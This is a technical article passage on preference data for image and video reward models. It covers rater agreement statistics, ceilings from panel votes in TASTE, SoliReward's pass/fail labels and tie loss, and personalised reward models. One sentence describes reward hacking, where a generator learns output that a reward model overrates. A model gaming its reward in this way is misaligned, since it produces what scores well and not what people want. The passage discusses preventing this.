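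If 75% of raters had favoured the popular screen on every pair, about 24 of the 600 pairs would have split 10–10 or 11–9. If opinion had been evenly divided on three quarters of the pairs, about 220 would have. The actual number was 106, which lies between these extremes. So the usual calculation is too optimistic about the divided pairs and too pessimistic about the clear ones, and adding votes equally to every pair would waste many of the added votes.

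### One vote per training pair

The main datasets behind image reward models mostly can't support that kind of analysis, because they keep one vote per training pair.

| Dataset | Who judges a training pair | Agreement | Where the agreement was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Apparently one rater per prompt | 65.3% between raters, 71.2% between researchers | 40 separate prompts |
| Pick-a-Pic | The person who wrote the prompt | 68.0% between outsiders and that person | 500 test pairs |
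| HPSv2 | One rater | 65.1% between raters, four best generators only | 400 test prompts with ten raters each |

Zhu and colleagues, who also provide the data behind the HPSv2 figure, report that its successor, HPSv3, also has one rater per training pair. The percentages in the table are not a ranking of data quality, because the Pick-a-Pic figure has a higher chance level and the HPSv2 figure leaves out the weak generators.

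Collecting one vote per pair isn't necessarily bad for training. With 15,000 votes, a team can label 15,000 pairs once or 3,000 pairs five times. Single-vote labels contain more errors, but they cover more kinds of images, and random errors partly cancel across similar pairs, as they do within a panel. However, the team can't check individual pairs, because a single vote for A looks the same whether 95% or 51% of people would have chosen it. A test set therefore needs several votes per pair, even when one is enough for training.

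The reward model in *ImageReward* chose the same image as a rater 65.1% of the time, while raters agreed with each other 65.3% of the time. The model may still have had room to improve. If raters deviate independently from a shared preference, and equally often on every pair, 65.3% agreement means each follows that preference about 78% of the time. A model that always chose the popular image would match a rater at that same rate. If opinion is more divided on some pairs than on others, the highest rate a model can reach is lower, but it still exceeds the raters' agreement with each other unless every pair is either unanimous or evenly divided.

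The same reasoning explains how PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on their data, could match the visitors' choices more often than people did (70.5% against 68.0%). A person's guess about someone else's choice includes that person's own taste, while a model can learn what most people choose. The gap comes to about a dozen of the 500 test pairs, though Kirstain and colleagues call the result superhuman.

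*ImageReward* also gives an example of the benefit of pooling several raters' votes. Its researchers agreed with individual raters 65.3% of the time and with the raters' majority 73.4% of the time. In the same table, individual raters agreed with the majority only 53.9% of the time, less often than they agreed with each other. This is hard to explain and is a reason to treat these figures with some caution.

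### How well could a model match a panel?

The designers in *TASTE* cast five votes on every pair, so their splits show how predictable a panel's verdict is.

| Split | Share of pairs | One designer matches the panel of five | One designer matches the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 80% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 60% | 30% |
| All pairs | 100% | 74.1% | 60.2% |

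Zhu and colleagues use 74.1% as the ceiling for a model that imitates a single designer:

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6 = 0.741.

This figure overstates how well each designer predicts the majority, because the designer's own vote is counted in that majority. Random voters would score 69%. The last column removes the designer's own vote and counts a 2–2 split among the other four as half a match. By that measure, a designer matches the others only about 60% of the time, and a sixth designer would probably do about as well against the original five.

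The sixth designer votes by personal taste, so a model could score higher by predicting the majority's choice. If it got every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and guessed on the 3–2 pairs, it would score 0.173 + 0.361 + 0.233, or 76.7%. Zhu and colleagues give this as a second ceiling, and it is the more sensible target for a model.

None of the nine existing systems tested agreed with the designers as much as 55% of the time, where chance was 50%. Three were scorers trained on human ratings. HPSv2.1, trained on more than 640,000 comparisons, did best of all at 54.3%, followed by PickScore at 52.2% and the LAION aesthetics predictor at 49.9%. The LAION predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, and it matched the designers only 41.1% of the time on whether the requested text was correct. These scorers therefore learned very little from general pictures that carried over to graphic design.

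The other six were open vision-language models acting as judges, with scores from 50.9% to 53.9%. Their main weakness was positional bias. Zhu and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, and the judges chose the same position both times on 44% to 87% of the pairs, scoring half a point for each. When a judge chose the same image both times, it matched the designers 55% to 66% of the time, although those pairs may have been easier. Size made little difference for Qwen3-VL, which scored 53.0%, 53.9% and 53.6% with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The test included none of the leading closed models, so it doesn't show how well the best current judges would do.

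Zhu and colleagues then trained a small network on the designers' votes. It reached 58.3% when it scored each image separately and 61.1% when it compared the two directly. By the fairer measure, this is about level with a new designer, though they describe it as 13 points short of a human rater. The network still misses many choices that all five designers found clear. It got only 65.3% of the unanimous pairs right, barely more than its 60.2% on the 3–2 splits.

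### Cleaning the labels

Some teams try to avoid disagreement by asking raters an easier question. For *SoliReward*, Lian and colleagues had raters pass or fail single videos on physical plausibility, subject deformity and prompt alignment. They then built training pairs from 250,000 labelled videos by matching a video that passed with one that failed. The two videos could come from different prompts.

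The training also used pairs of passing videos as ties. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a pair is

L = −μ log σ(Δ) − (1 − μ) log σ(−Δ),

where σ is the logistic function, μ is 1 for a pass against a fail, and μ is 0.5 for two passes. For a tie the loss is smallest when Δ is zero, so training pulls the scores of passing videos together. This is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a generator learns to produce something that the reward model overrates. Lian and colleagues did not treat two failing videos as a tie, because one could be much worse than the other.

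Raters agreed more on the pass/fail labels (alpha of 0.49) than on comparisons (0.35), but the test may exaggerate the gap. The kappa and raw agreement for comparisons imply that chance agreement was about 30%, which is only possible with at least four answer options. If some of those options differed only in strength, like "better" and "much better", the comparisons could look less consistent than they were.

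Pairing videos across prompts worked about as well as pairing them within prompts. On videos from other generators, accuracy was 79.5% against 79.2% for physics and deformity, and 60.3% against 59.3% for prompt alignment. Pairing across prompts lets a team use prompts for which it has only one video. But some prompts are easier than others, so the model might learn that beach scenes tend to beat videos of squats. Only test pairs drawn from the same prompt would expose that shortcut.

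The finished reward model scored 80.1% on physics and deformity, against 71.6% for the best rival, though the rivals had not been trained on the same definition of a pass. On prompt alignment, it and the best rival both scored about 60%. Lian and colleagues then used it to tune the video generator HunyuanVideo, whose score on an automatic test of how realistically it shows people rose from 0.843 to 0.900. When the reward model was trained without the tied pairs, the score rose only to 0.869. A human vote on the tuned generator's videos would better test whether people prefer them.

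This method works better for faults than for matters of taste. Two videos can both pass even though most people find one far more beautiful, and treating them as tied would teach the model to ignore that difference. Lian and colleagues recommend using ties only for criteria on which two passing videos are nearly equal in quality.

#### Learning a distribution of scores

In August 2026, Zhai and colleagues published a method that discards the ratings with the most disagreement, even though its reward model predicts a distribution of scores instead of a single number. Each video had four ratings, and they called an item reliable if all four matched, or if three matched and the fourth was one step away. On that test, 28.8% of the items were unreliable for how well the action matched the prompt, and 42.9% for motion. They trained a scoring model on the reliable items and used it to replace the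 ratings on the others.

They then trained the reward model partly with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. But their target was a single score for each criterion, so the distance is smallest when the model puts all its probability on that score. If two raters give a video a 2 and two others give it a 4, the method might replace all four ratings with a 3, which nobody chose. A method that kept the disagreement would use the two 2s and two 4s as the target.

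Compared with training on the original ratings, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.6% for action and from 65.7% to 71.7% for motion. With ties left out, it rose from 80.3% to 83.3% for action and from 86.4% to 87.9% for motion. The test set had only 100 pairs, so each gain comes from one to six pairs. The gains would need a much larger test to be convincing, preferably one that includes videos on which people disagree.

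### Should a reward model keep the disagreement?

Averaging away disagreement is easiest to justify for factual criteria. If one rater in five misses a misspelled word, the reward model shouldn't learn that 20% of people like the misspelling. Averaging is also practical, because most users will never supply enough votes to train a model of their own, and a generator needs a default for them.

When raters disagree because their tastes differ, training a generator on their votes can serve the minority badly. Suppose 55% of people prefer light screens. A generator tuned to produce the highest-scoring screen may make a light one every time, giving the other 45% the opposite of what they want.

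Training on soft labels keeps some of the information. A hard label records only that A won, whether the vote was 5–0 or 3–2. A soft label replaces μ in the loss above with q, A's share of the votes. The loss is then smallest when σ(Δ) = q, or when the score difference is ln(q / (1 − q)). That difference is 0.41 for a 3–2 vote and 1.39 for a 4–1 vote, so the model learns which preferences are close. Training on every individual vote has the same effect without computing q.

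In the *TASTE* experiments, soft and hard labels gave about the same accuracy. That isn't strong evidence against soft labels, because accuracy only measures whether the model picks the winner. A better test would check whether about 60% of new raters prefer an option when the model predicts that 60% will. Soft labels alone wouldn't help the 45% who want dark screens, since the light ones would still score higher.

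#### Predicting one person's votes

A personal reward model can serve both groups, provided that individual taste is predictable. Researchers have tested this in three ways.

| Votes | Shared model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| Phone screens, 360 training votes per person | 57.5% | 60.2% |
| Phone screens, 8 votes from a new person | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| Pick-a-Pic, 31 to 60 training pairs per person | 69.3% | 77.1% |

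In the test with 360 votes, Peng and colleagues compared a model trained on one person's votes with a model trained on all 20 people's votes. The personal model used a twentieth of the data and still did better, though by less than three percentage points. This is hard to explain if the differences between people are only noise.

The test with eight votes used a different method, which treats a new person as a mixture of earlier raters and gives more weight to those who made similar choices. This method was 61.1% accurate before the new person had voted, and the eight votes added less than one percentage point.

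The Pick-a-Pic result is much larger. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, start with about 500 visual attributes, such as colour palette and mood, and compress them into 50 dimensions. A shared network scores each image on these dimensions, and the reward for user u is

r_u = (G + b_u) · s,

where s is the list of 50 scores, G holds the weights that all users share, and b_u holds one user's deviations from them. Only b_u has to be learned for each person, and a penalty keeps it small when there are few votes.

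Part of the gain of nearly eight points may not reflect taste. Pick-a-Pic users wrote their own prompts, so a personal model can learn what kind of picture someone usually asks for. The website also kept the winning image on screen for the next comparison, so one person's votes often share a prompt and an image. If related votes fall on both sides of the split between training and test data, the model can do well by recognising pictures that won in the training data. The phone-screen tests avoid these problems because everyone judged the same pairs and no screen appeared in both training and test data.

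For now, improving shared models may help more than building personal ones. The phone-screen raters sided with the majority on about 70% of their votes, so a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right about that often. The shared model was right only 61.1% of the time, so predicting common preferences better could add about nine points. Gains beyond that would require information about the individual rater.

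Peng and colleagues also used their eight-vote method to pick the best of 16 newly generated screens for 12 new people. Its choices won 60.4% of comparisons, compared with 50.9% for an AI judge that chose from the same screens after reading each person's written description of their taste. This is promising for a few minutes of voting, but the study didn't test the method without the eight personal votes, so most of the advantage may have come from preferences the earlier 20 raters shared.
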